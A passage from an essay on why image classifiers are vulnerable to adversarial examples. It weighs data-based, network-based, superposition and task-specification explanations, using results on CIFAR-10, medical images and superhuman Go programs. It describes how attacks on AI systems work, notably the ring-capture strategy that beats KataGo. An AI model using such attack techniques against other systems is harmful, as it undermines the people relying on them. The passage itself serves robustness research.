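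In a reply published with Nakkiran's article, Ilyas and colleagues accepted both demonstrations. They had claimed only that useful non-robust features exist and cause part of the vulnerability, so fixing every flaw of the kind Nakkiran found would still leave networks open to attack. They also pointed out that new networks could not learn from the examples that did not transfer, which strengthens the link between transfer and predictive patterns. This is a fair defense of the data view as a partial explanation, but it means accepting that a network can be fragile for reasons other than its data.

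### What ordinary attacks exploit

Nakkiran set out to find model-specific flaws, and Crawford and colleagues measured how often an ordinary attack exploits such flaws. They trained five ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds, and attacked the first. For each successful attack, they averaged the other four networks' outputs on the original picture and on the altered one, and calculated the distance between the two averages. They divided this by the typical distance between two unaltered pictures, one with the original label and one with the label the attack produced.

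A score of 1 means the alteration affects the other networks as much as replacing the dog with a real ship would. A score near 0 means their output hardly changes, so the attack exploits a flaw in the first network alone. In the table, scores below 0.10 count as model-specific flaws. The table also includes a network trained by sharpness-aware minimization, a method that adjusts the weights so that the loss stays low even after the worst small change to them.

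| Largest change per value | Ordinary training: accuracy under attack | Ordinary training: successful attacks that exploit flaws | Sharpness-aware training: accuracy under attack | Sharpness-aware training: successful attacks that exploit flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

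Small attacks on the ordinary network mostly exploit its own flaws, while larger ones mostly manipulate patterns that all five networks use. Crawford and colleagues give two reasons. First, exploiting a flaw often takes a smaller change than reversing a predictive pattern, so small attacks can often exploit only flaws. Second, attacks follow the gradient, which points mainly toward predictive patterns because those patterns shaped the network's responses throughout training. A large enough attack will therefore usually manipulate those patterns.

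The percentages describe what one kind of attack exploits at a given strength, so the 0.2% in the last row is not the frequency of flaws in the network. Any change that fits within 1/255 also fits within 8/255, and Nakkiran found flaws within 8/255 for nearly every picture. The percentages also depend on the threshold. At 1/255, the share of flaws is 64.3% with a threshold of 0.10 but 23.1% with a threshold of 0.01. Crawford and colleagues accept that the two kinds of adversarial example probably lie on a continuum.

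They also ran a test that does not depend on the score. During training they had randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recolored the pictures, which pushes a network toward features that survive such changes. They made two sets of adversarial examples with changes of up to 16/255, one with the standard attack and one with Nakkiran's method, and applied the same random changes to both. The attacked network kept the wrong label for 95.1% of the standard examples. It kept the wrong label for only 3.9% of the non-transferring examples made with Nakkiran's method, and returned to the right one for 85.7%. These flaws are so narrow that moving the picture slightly usually undoes the attack. The attacks in this test did not allow for the cropping, though an attacker who expected it could try to.

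The results for sharpness-aware training are further evidence that the two weaknesses are distinct. The method made flaws much rarer among the weakest attacks, and the network withstood more of those attacks. Crawford and colleagues also measured how large a change an attack guided by the other four networks needs to fool the tested network. The average was 0.013 per value (about 3/255) for both the ordinary network and the sharpness-aware one, and 0.051 (about 13/255) for an adversarially trained network. Sharpness-aware training removed many flaws but left the non-robust features as fragile as before.

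Adversarial training helped with both problems but solved neither. Far fewer attacks of up to 8/255 succeeded against the adversarially trained network, but 36.6% of the successful ones exploited flaws specific to that network.

All five networks share the ResNet-50 architecture. If something in that design made every copy fragile in the same way, an attack on one network would also affect the other four, and the measure would wrongly count it as a manipulation of the data's patterns. The measure can therefore show that a weakness belongs to one set of weights, but not that a shared weakness comes from the data. The relabeling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, in which networks learned to classify real pictures, are better evidence for that.

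### Storing more features than there are dimensions

The flaws described so far could be accidents of training. Superposition would be a more systematic cause of fragility within the network. A layer represents a picture as a list of numbers, and researchers often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. A layer with *m* numbers has room for only *m* directions at right angles to each other. If the network stores more than *m* features, as it does in superposition, some of their directions must overlap, and a change in one feature affects the values the network computes for others.

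The smallest useful example has three features in a plane. Let their directions be three vectors of length 1, **v**₁, **v**₂ and **v**₃, each at 120 degrees to the other two. If the features have strengths *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃, the layer holds the vector

**h** = *a*₁**v**₁ + *a*₂**v**₂ + *a*₃**v**₃.

To read off feature 1, a later layer takes the dot product of **h** with **v**₁. The dot product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, and the cosine of 120 degrees is −1/2, so the result is

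*a*₁ − (*a*₂ + *a*₃)/2.

When only feature 1 is present, with a strength of 1, the three readouts are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A ReLU, a component of many networks that replaces negative numbers with zero, would recover the three strengths perfectly. The arrangement works well as long as features rarely occur together. But if an adversary raises features 2 and 3 by 1 each, the readout of feature 1 falls from 1 to 0, although feature 1 itself has not changed. The three vectors now cancel exactly, so the layer no longer represents any of the three features.

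With more features, an adversary can spread the change more thinly. In the plane, a change to the three strengths with a total length of 1 can shift a readout by at most √1.5, or about 1.22, compared with 1 if every feature had its own dimension. If *n* features are spread evenly over *m* dimensions, the largest shift is √(*n*/*m*), which is about 2.24 for 100 features in 20 dimensions. As in the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues, many small contributions add up because the adversary makes them all push the same way, but here they come from internal features instead of pixels. Natural pictures seldom contain the required combination, so a network can be accurate on ordinary test pictures and still be vulnerable.

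### Experiments on superposition

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), traces this idea to a 2022 report by Elhage and colleagues. In that report's small artificial networks, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis (2025) went much further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, proposing that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples.

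Their artificial networks compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then try to reconstruct them. Such a network stores more features when each feature is rarer in the data, so the researchers could control superposition by changing how often features occurred. They trained 30 networks, with each feature present in 10% to 100% of inputs, and attacked them with changes of up to a tenth of the average input's length. When they calculated the attacks directly from the weights, the correlation between vulnerability and the number of features per dimension was about 0.99. A more common gradient attack showed the same general trend, except for one dip where the features lay in opposite pairs.

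Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse direction and found that adversarial training made these networks more robust and reduced the number of features they stored. In one pair they compared closely, features overlapped about twice as much in the ordinary network as in the robust one. The robust networks were often harder to attack than their level of superposition would predict, which suggests that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

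The evidence from realistic networks is weaker, because nobody can set the amount of superposition in them or measure it directly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of learned features. For ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet, the autoencoders rebuilt the activity of more robust networks more accurately from the same number of features, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They also found that a strong attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, as expected if attacks work by activating many overlapping features. However, a weaker single-step attack raised it only to 128.

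Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, a paper first released in 2025, derived the form that an attack should take and then checked it. In their artificial task, each input contains some evidence for every class, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence in total. Since the rule is explicit, they could verify that an altered input still had the same right answer. The network compresses the input into *m* dimensions and reads off a score for each of *k* classes. If **w**ₛ and **w**ₜ are the directions it uses to score the true class and the target class, the most damaging change of a given length is proportional to

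*W*ᵀ(**w**ₜ − **w**ₛ),

where *W* is the matrix that compresses the input. When the class directions overlap, this formula also changes the evidence for classes that have nothing to do with the two in question.

Attacks found by ordinary gradient search closely matched the formula. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for random ones, was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Accuracy under attack also fell as more classes were crowded into two dimensions, from 98.7% for two classes to 75.8% for four, 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight. The number of classes alone doesn't explain the fall, since a network with five classes and five dimensions scored 92.0%. When there were as many dimensions as classes, the directions settled at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks changed the network's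 answer without also changing the right one.

They then trained vision transformers, a type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the final scores. An attack that made the classifier label a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps between the class directions. Across attacks, the correlation between the predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

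The same experiment suggests a limit to the explanation. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was 57.6% with two dimensions and 89.1% with ten. Under changes of up to 2/255, it fell to 11.5% and 13.8%, so the attacks reversed about 80% of correct answers with two dimensions and about 85% with ten. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that the vulnerability is not just a result of low capacity. But relieving the crowding in the final layer did not make the networks harder to fool, so crowding there cannot be the main source of their vulnerability. Overlap in earlier layers might be, but the experiment did not measure it. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

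### Why adversarial training might reduce superposition

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, so it has fewer to store and less need to overlap them. This explanation links superposition to the data view. He tested it with the same kind of network, again with 100 features and 20 dimensions. He multiplied the values of 30 features, designated robust, by 6 and those of the other 70, designated non-robust, by 0.2. At all four sparsity levels he tried, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features, while the ordinary network kept all 100 features at the two highest levels.

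The match is perfect, but the experiment's design made a match hard to avoid. The adversary could change the input by a tenth of its average length, which in these data was about five times the largest value a non-robust feature could take. It could therefore erase or fake any of these features, while the network gained very little from storing them. Errors are squared, so a feature scaled by 0.2 matters only 1/900 as much as one scaled by 6. The task was also reconstruction, so there were no labels for a feature to predict. The experiment shows that the proposed causal chain can occur, but not how much it contributes in an image classifier.

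Evidence from larger networks is mixed. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimated how many features a layer effectively uses by measuring how evenly its activity is spread over the features that a sparse autoencoder finds. If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should lower this number everywhere. It lowered the number by up to 60% on tasks with ten classes, but raised it to as much as double on tasks with two. Single-layer networks with eight hidden units lost features, while those with 512 gained them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features and the deeper ones gained many.

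Networks can therefore become more robust while using more features, which contradicts the simple version of the theory. A weaker version could still be true, because networks with the same number of features can arrange them differently, and some arrangements may be safer than others. Both sets of results also depend on how well sparse autoencoders recover a network's features. Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples connect overlapping features to vulnerability, but that it is not yet known how common the mechanism is in ordinary deep networks.

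### How well superposition explains transfer

If the errors come from one network's weights, it is not obvious why adversarial examples should transfer to a network with different weights. One possible explanation is the geometry of superposition. Stevinson and colleagues prove that if one network's internal directions are a rotated copy of another's, the same change to the input is the best attack on both, because rotation preserves the overlaps between directions. They argue that the data can push separately trained networks toward the same arrangement, because features that often occur together interfere less when their directions are suitably spaced.

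They tested this with artificial data in which they controlled how features occurred together. When features occurred independently, networks with different seeds arranged them differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When features came in pairs, 33% transferred. When all the features followed a single cyclic pattern, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% of attacks transferred. In this setting, the account is a good predictor of when attacks will transfer.

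The link between how a network arranges classes and whether attacks transfer has not been shown for photographs, where Stevinson and colleagues compared the arrangements but did not measure transfer. Vision transformers that they trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 developed similar arrangements from different seeds, such as placing "cat" near "dog". But when they started from a transformer already trained on millions of other pictures, the classes ended up evenly spaced and in a different order each time. They suggest this happened because the network made almost no mistakes, so no pair of classes was harder to separate than any other. If the arrangement in the final layer governs transfer, attacks should transfer poorly between such networks. This prediction is worth testing because people mostly use large pretrained networks.

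Results for adversarially trained networks raise another difficulty. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared 36 convolutional networks and vision transformers, and found that adversarial examples made on adversarially trained networks transfer significantly better than those made on ordinary ones. Gorton and Lewis believe that adversarial training reduces interference. If it does, and if shared interference were the main cause of transfer, one would expect these examples to transfer worse. The results of Crawford and colleagues suggest a simpler reason. An adversarially trained network has fewer flaws that a small change can exploit, so a successful attack more often has to alter patterns that other networks also use.

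Even where the geometric account succeeds, the shared cause is in the data. Networks with different seeds come to resemble each other because they learned from pictures in which the same things occur together. Superposition may explain how this shared pattern becomes a shared weakness, but that explanation still depends on the pattern.

### Whether networks fail on the same ordinary photographs

Another way to test how much the errors depend on the network is to use unaltered photographs. Zhang and colleagues had identified 2,140 ImageNet pictures, 4.3% of the validation set, that an ordinary ResNet-50 got wrong and an adversarially trained one got right. If misleading patterns in the pictures caused these errors, repeating the comparison with other pairs of networks should turn up many of the same pictures. To measure the overlap between two groups of pictures, they divided the number in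 both groups by the number in either, so identical groups would score 1.

Across architectures, the overlap was typically below 0.15, which is hardly more than the difficulty of the pictures alone might produce. The ResNet-50 misclassified about 12,000 pictures in all, and two random samples of 2,140 from those would overlap by about 0.10. The groups differed considerably even within one architecture. When Zhang and colleagues kept the same ordinary network and changed only the strength of the attacks used to train the robust one, the overlap was between 0.40 and 0.47.

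Cropping the pictures had a similar effect. A 2% crop replaced about a third of the group, leaving an overlap of 0.46 with the original. An 8% crop reduced the overlap to 0.35, while the size of the group stayed close to 2,300. An engineer could therefore predict fairly well how many such errors a new network will make, but not which pictures they will affect.

This fits the network view, but Zhang and colleagues did not compare two ordinary networks trained from different seeds. Any two classifiers with about 76% accuracy will disagree on some pictures, and one will sometimes be right where the other is wrong. Without knowing how often that happens, we cannot tell how much of the 4.3% is related to robustness and how much is ordinary variation between networks. Either way, which pictures are involved depends heavily on the network.

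### How far both views can be true

The data view and the network view conflict only if each is meant to explain every adversarial example, and neither does. Networks trained on relabeled adversarial examples can learn to classify real photographs, so they must be learning something about the data that could not come from flaws in a single set of weights. Nakkiran's black and white squares contain no fragile pattern, but his network was still fragile. Both views can be partly right, even about a single picture, because a standard attack and Nakkiran's attack can both succeed on it within the same limit.

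Superposition blurs the line between errors that come from the data and errors that come from the network. The data determine which patterns are worth storing and how often they occur together, while the network's width and the course of its training determine how much the stored patterns overlap. Stevinson and colleagues point out that the same feature could be robust in a network that stores it away from the directions that decide the label, and fragile in one that does not. This is compatible with the view of Ilyas and colleagues that robustness depends only on the feature, the data and the permitted changes, because they define a feature as a function of the input, and two networks that store the same visible property differently compute different functions of the pixels. Fragility can then come from the data and the network together, and there may be no definite answer to how much each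 contributes.

The distinction still matters in practice because the two weaknesses call for different precautions. A model-specific flaw seldom fools a second network and often disappears when someone crops the picture, so comparing several networks' answers would catch many of these errors. An attacker also generally needs detailed access to the network to find such a flaw. Non-robust features lack these protections, since an attack on them can work against networks the attacker has never seen. Model-specific flaws make a system's behavior harder to predict, however. An engineer can learn about shared features by studying any network trained on similar data, but a list of one network's flaws may be out of date as soon as she retrains it.

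## The view that a fuller task description would be enough

On one view, the model is fragile because the task was badly stated. People wanted a model that names the animal and ignores changes too small to matter, but they trained it only for accuracy on a collection of pictures, so it learned to be accurate on pictures of that kind. Someone can hold this view without deciding how much of the fragility comes from the data and how much from the network.

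The argument is strongest for non-robust features. If faint patterns in the data help predict the labels, then "maximize accuracy on this distribution" already implies that a good model will use them. In the Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues, the fitted rule is fragile even when its parameters are exactly right, so an engineer could predict the fragility from the data and the objective without training a network. The network is not to blame for using these patterns, because nobody specified that it should avoid them.

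Proponents of this view can also reply to premise (2), that no task description mentions the patterns, by arguing that a description doesn't have to list them. It can require the same answer for every picture within a certain distance of the original, which rules out reliance on any pattern that a change of that size can reverse, including patterns nobody has discovered. This requirement also covers model-specific flaws, because it concerns only the model's outputs, whatever the cause of an error.

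### What a task-level account explains

Hamrick and Mohamed say that an account at Marr's computational level covers a system's goal, its inputs and outputs, and the mathematics that expresses the goal. They describe the goal of a convolutional network, a common type of image classifier, as producing a compact representation of a scene that stays the same under certain changes, such as moving an object across the frame. That goal suits a system that names objects, since an object's name doesn't depend on its position, but not one that has to locate them. The goal therefore already includes what the system should ignore, and a requirement to ignore faint changes in the pixels would be another requirement of this kind.

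They also discuss hospital software that predicts when a patient will deteriorate. Here the computational level includes whether a prediction leaves staff enough time to act, how to deal with imbalances between groups of patients, and what unintended consequences might follow. Such a task description contains far more than a dataset and a loss. People who hold the task view can fairly say that "maximize accuracy" never adequately described what anyone wanted.

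Ku and colleagues compare this kind of explanation to using aerodynamics to understand how birds fly. We can predict some of a system's properties from the problem it has to solve. Besides the letter-counting result, they describe a test in which GPT-4 decoded messages written in a simple cipher. Its accuracy was 51% when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable sequence of words, as expected of a model trained to predict text.

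This predicts a trend but does not identify which messages GPT-4 will get wrong. Ku and colleagues also compare models with ideal solutions and treat departures as behavior to explain at another level. For instance, the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, but GPT-4's estimates systematically did not. By this standard, the task-level account successfully explains the use of non-robust features, because an ideal predictor would use them too. Model-specific flaws are departures from the ideal, so knowing the objective does not help an engineer predict them, though a better objective might still penalize them.

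### Adding the missing requirement

Adversarial training is the most direct attempt to correct the task. If θ stands for all the network's weights, it looks for

min over θ of E[max over δ in Δ(*x*) of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*)],

which is the lowest average loss after the worst allowed change to each picture. If "no change" is the only member of Δ(*x*), this is the ordinary training objective. The perturbation set is thus the whole of the addition. In words, the new task is "name the animal, and still name it correctly however anyone alters the picture within these limits".

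A variant called TRADES, which Mouton and colleagues used, keeps the original task and the addition apart:

*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + β · KL(*f*(*x*) ‖ *f*(*x* + δ\*)).

Here *f*(*x*) is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the labels, and δ\* is the worst change. The first term is the ordinary loss. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the network gives the same probabilities for both versions of the picture, and rises as the probabilities diverge. It does not include the correct label, so it penalizes any change in the answer, even from wrong to right. The number β weights consistency against accuracy on unaltered pictures. Someone has to choose β, because the words "name the animal" do not determine it, and Mouton and colleagues set it to 5.

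Finding the worst change exactly is impractical for a large network, so training uses a search that may miss it. Mouton and colleagues took ten steps of projected gradient descent for each picture, which made training take about ten times as much computation. A network can do well against the changes this search finds and still fail on others, and only a proof can cover every change in the set.

### Current robust accuracy

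RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests adversarially trained models with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 entries, published between 2018 and 2024, with ordinary classifiers. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, and 75.28% after changes of up to 8/255 per value. The best ordinary model classified 99.50% of unaltered pictures correctly.

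On the 10,000 test pictures, this means about 640 errors for the robust model and 50 for the best ordinary one when nobody interferes. Under attack, the robust model makes about 2,470 errors, whereas ordinary networks get almost everything wrong. The averages are less favorable:

| Pictures and largest change | Robust models | Mean accuracy, unaltered | Mean accuracy, under attack | Best ordinary model, unaltered | Mean gap to an ordinary model of similar architecture |
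|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 99.5% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 99.5% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 96.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

The last column is the fairest measure of what a model loses by being robust, because the best ordinary models often differ in design from the robust ones. It is still approximate, because for about half the models Bunzel had no published figure for the same architecture and used one for a related architecture. A robust model beat its ordinary counterpart in only two cases, each time by about 0.4 points.

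The task view can explain the lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. Robust training discourages the use of patterns that help with prediction, so the new task description implies some loss of accuracy.

The errors under attack are harder to explain this way. The most robust model still fails on about a quarter of the pictures, although its designers stated the requirement and trained for it. The two requirements also do not seem to conflict on most of these pictures, since a person who recognizes the original will usually recognize a copy altered this slightly. Adversarial training has made a large difference, but adding a requirement to the objective does not guarantee that the trained network meets it.

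### The trade-off in medical images

Medical images are a good test of the task view because their conditions of use are easier to describe than those of photographs in general. A hospital may know whether its scanners produce noisy images. Mouton and colleagues took five collections of small medical images, including CT scans, ultrasound images and tissue samples, and trained networks on each in three ways. The first network was trained normally and could use all features. The second was trained adversarially, with changes of up to 4/255 per value, so it relied mainly on robust features. The third was trained on altered images with random target labels, as in the relabeling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, and had to rely on non-robust features.

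They tested the networks on the original test images and on copies corrupted by noise, blur, altered contrast, compression and other changes. They reported balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class so that common diagnoses don't dominate the result. The table gives the results for PathMNIST (tissue images) and OctMNIST (retinal scans).

| Dataset | Training | Original images | Corrupted images | Attacks up to 4/255 |
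|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Ordinary, all features | 88.55% | 24.89% | 0% |
| PathMNIST | Adversarial, mainly robust features | 76.08% | 45.78% | 57.45% |
| OctMNIST | Ordinary, all features | 82.90% | 27.72% | 0% |
| OctMNIST | Adversarial, mainly robust features | 72.60% | 60.90% | 59.00% |

Non-robust features help on the original images. The network that had to rely on them alone scored 59.24% on PathMNIST, where guessing would give 11%, and adding them to robust features raised accuracy by 12 points. But on corrupted images, the adversarially trained network did better, by 21 points on PathMNIST, by 33 points on OctMNIST, and in all the other collections except a set of chest X-rays labeled for pneumonia.

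Which network is better therefore depends on the images it will have to classify. If a fraction *p* of them are corrupted like those in the test, the adversarially trained network has the higher overall accuracy on PathMNIST when

20.89*p* > 12.47(1 − *p*),

that is, when more than about 37% of the images are corrupted. For OctMNIST the threshold is about 24%. A hospital with cleaner images would do better with the ordinary network, unless it also had to worry about attacks. This fits the task view well, because the choice turns on a fact about the hospital that the instruction "classify this tissue" leaves out.

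Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment has limits. They used one type of network on images only 32 pixels square, and they generated the corruptions artificially instead of collecting images from other hospitals. They also didn't train any network on corrupted images, which is a more obvious way to prepare for them and might have narrowed the gap.

### Choosing the perturbation set

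To add the requirement, someone has to decide which changes are too small to matter, and the usual choices capture this poorly. Moving a photograph one pixel to the left makes no difference to a person, but it changes pixel values by far more than 8/255 wherever a dark edge meets a bright background, so it falls outside the perturbation set. So do the changes caused by fog, blur or a new camera.

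On the medical dataset PathMNIST, the adversarially trained network scored 57.45% against an adversary who searched for the worst change within 4/255, the kind of change it had trained for. It scored only 45.78% on corruptions that it had not trained for and that nobody had designed to fool it. Training for one set of changes can even reduce robustness to another. On ordinary photographs, adversarial training has reduced accuracy under simulated fog from 85.7% to 55.3%.

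The set we want contains every change that leaves the right answer the same. Turning that definition into a procedure would require a program that could tell, for any altered picture, whether it still shows a dog, and that program would already be the classifier we were trying to build. In practice, researchers use limits on distance, which are easy to calculate but only roughly match what people consider the same picture.

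A defender of the task view can reply that specifications in other fields are also incomplete but still useful. A bridge engineer designs for stated loads and wind speeds, and revises those figures after an unexpected failure. Similarly, researchers can add rotations, blur and fog to the perturbation set without studying the inside of a network, because the set describes what people count as the same picture.

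I have no objection to fuller task descriptions as engineering advice, but recommending them means accepting the conclusion that a task-level specification is not yet a complete guide to control.

 The list of changes will always depend on what people have thought to include, and the adversary can look for something they left out.

### Ignoring changes that matter

A perturbation set can also be too large. Suppose the only sign of a small lesion in a scan is a patch 3/255 brighter than the tissue around it, and the perturbation set allows changes of up to 4/255 per value. The scan with the patch and the same scan without it are then in each other's perturbation sets. The correct answers are "lesion" and "healthy", but the requirement is that a model give both scans the same answer, so no model can meet it and be right about both. If healthy scans are more common, a model gets the lowest loss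 by ignoring the patch and answering "healthy" to both.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) drew attention to this kind of failure in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. The model's answer stays the same when the right answer changes, whereas an ordinary adversarial example changes only the model's answer. A test that only checks whether the model's answers are stable would count the unchanged answer as a success.

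The obvious remedy is to make the set of allowed changes smaller where small changes matter. The notation Δ(*x*) allows a different set for each picture, although the benchmarks above apply the same limit to all of them. A radiologist could mark regions where faint detail is important, or supply pairs of nearly identical scans with different diagnoses. Both would improve the task description, but they require expert judgment about individual images, so a short general rule would no longer be enough. The drop in accuracy on PathMNIST raises the same problem, because the accuracy figures do not show whether the adversarially trained network stopped using meaningless regularities or fine tissue texture that a pathologist would want it to use.

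### Go, where the rules and the goal are exact

Both of these difficulties come from the vagueness of "the same picture". The board game Go has no such vagueness. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups by surrounding them. The rules define which moves are legal and who has won. An opponent may play any legal move, so nobody has to decide which moves a program should withstand. If an incomplete task description were the whole problem, a very strong Go program should be hard to exploit.

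In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to attack KataGo, a leading open-source Go program. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it loses to human amateurs. It wins by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounding the ring. KataGo does not defend the ring in time and loses all of it. The attack also worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without computer help.

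There is a good reply from the task view. KataGo learned through self-play, in which a program plays against copies of itself, so its training objective was to beat opponents like itself. The task was to beat anyone. In the form used for adversarial training, the full objective would be

max over θ of min over π of E[result of θ against π],

where π is the opponent's strategy. A program that reached this optimum could not be exploited. Self-play rarely produces the rings, so KataGo had little opportunity to learn about them. On this account, Go is another case where people trained for a proxy.

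In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether bringing training closer to the real task would solve the problem. They examined three defenses. KataGo's developers were already starting some training games from positions with rings. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they trained an attacker, trained KataGo to beat it, and trained the attacker again. They also built a Go program on a vision transformer, in case KataGo's convolutional network was at fault. They then trained new attackers that could query the defended programs' networks but not access their weights.

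| Program under attack | New attacker's strategy | Program's search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more such positions | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring, from the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
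| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The search figures count visits, a measure of how much the program looks ahead before it moves. The defenses helped. KataGo usually beat the attackers it had trained against, and the separately trained attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo searched 4,096 visits per move. But every defended program lost often to at least one new attacker, and training the attacker often took only a small fraction of the computation used to train the program, less than 5% for the separately trained attacker. Most of the new strategies were variations on the ring that people find no harder to defend against than the original. A person needs to learn only once that a ring of stones can be captured like any other group, but what the programs learned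 about one kind of ring did not reliably carry over to others.

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones, predicting that it will capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids, so the network had the relevant part of the task description when it made the mistake. The rule hardly ever affects which move is best, which may be why training did not teach the network to use the information here.

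A defender of the task view can still say that the minimax objective is correct and that these programs did not reach it. Tseng and colleagues suggest ways to get closer, such as training against a much wider variety of attackers or updating a program while it is in use. One obstacle is the computation needed to find attacks, which in the nine-round experiment was 18 times the amount needed to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues also found that an exact goal did not give them a practical standard of robustness, so they had to write their own. It required, among other things, that a program not make game-losing blunders that a human would avoid, and that an attacker take a lot of computation to train. But if the correct objective is already known and the trained program still falls short of it, a more careful statement of the task will not reveal where the program will fail. This is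 step (4) of the argument about specifications, in a setting where the specification has no gaps.

Later work has made Go programs stronger without clearly removing the weakness. *ResTNet* (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers and significantly reduced the ring attack's average success rate from 70.44%. Tseng and colleagues describe the hybrid as more robust but still vulnerable. KataGo released its first official version to support transformer models in July 2026 and began moving its self-play to them in August. Its announcements describe the new models as stronger and more efficient but give no results against ring attacks. Since the earlier transformer lost 78% of its games to such an attack, the change of architecture alone is weak evidence that the weakness has been fixed.

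Two events in 2026 illustrate the gap between strength and robustness. In July, the Korean champion Shin Jin-seo lost his first game against KataGo and won the next two, as 천 reported in *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다* (2026). He had a two-stone head start, so the result does not show that he could beat the program on even terms. In August, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said that people can beat the best programs by playing chaotic, apparently senseless moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His remark, made on a livestream, is weaker evidence than a controlled test, but it agrees with what Wang and colleagues found when human experts copied their attacker.

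## Whether people can perceive these features, and whether using them is a mistake

People can add to a task description only what they think to include. According to premises (1) and (2) of the argument about specifications, people don't describe the patterns behind adversarial examples because they don't perceive them. "Perceive" could mean three things. People might notice the change to a picture, the change might influence their judgment even if they don't notice it, or they might count the altered pattern as evidence for a label. Experiments on people give different answers for each meaning.

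### Noticing a change

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) includes a survey in which 330 people each judged whether 50 pictures of birds had been altered. Ten pictures were unaltered, and the rest had changes of up to 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255 per pixel value. People did poorly on the two smallest sizes but detected most changes of 4/255 and over 80% of those of 8/255. They had seen examples beforehand and knew what to look for, so people who are not looking for alterations would probably notice fewer.

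The common limit of 8/255 is therefore often visible, at least on pictures of this size. But on the same collection of bird pictures, an attack with changes of only 1/255 reduced an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 73.7% to 0.15%.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that attacks within 8/255 on one type of classifier "not infrequently" changed the apparent class of small CIFAR-100 pictures for people too. This observation was informal and was not tested in an experiment. If it is right, the usual perturbation set is too large for some of those pictures.

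### Being influenced by a change

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* was an early test of whether adversarial changes influence people. Its 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of masking patterns, and chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". The researchers made the changes by attacking ten convolutional networks at once, each with an added layer that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does. The changes were up to 32/255 per value, which is easy to see, but viewers with unlimited time generally still gave the original label.

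As a control, the researchers flipped each change upside down before adding it to the picture, so that it kept its size and texture but no longer lined up with the picture. People made more mistakes with the real changes than with the flipped ones, though this was true of only 22 of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs. In another condition, neither label was right, so a person might see an airplane altered toward "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. People chose the label the attack targeted more often than chance, which a loss of picture quality alone would not explain.

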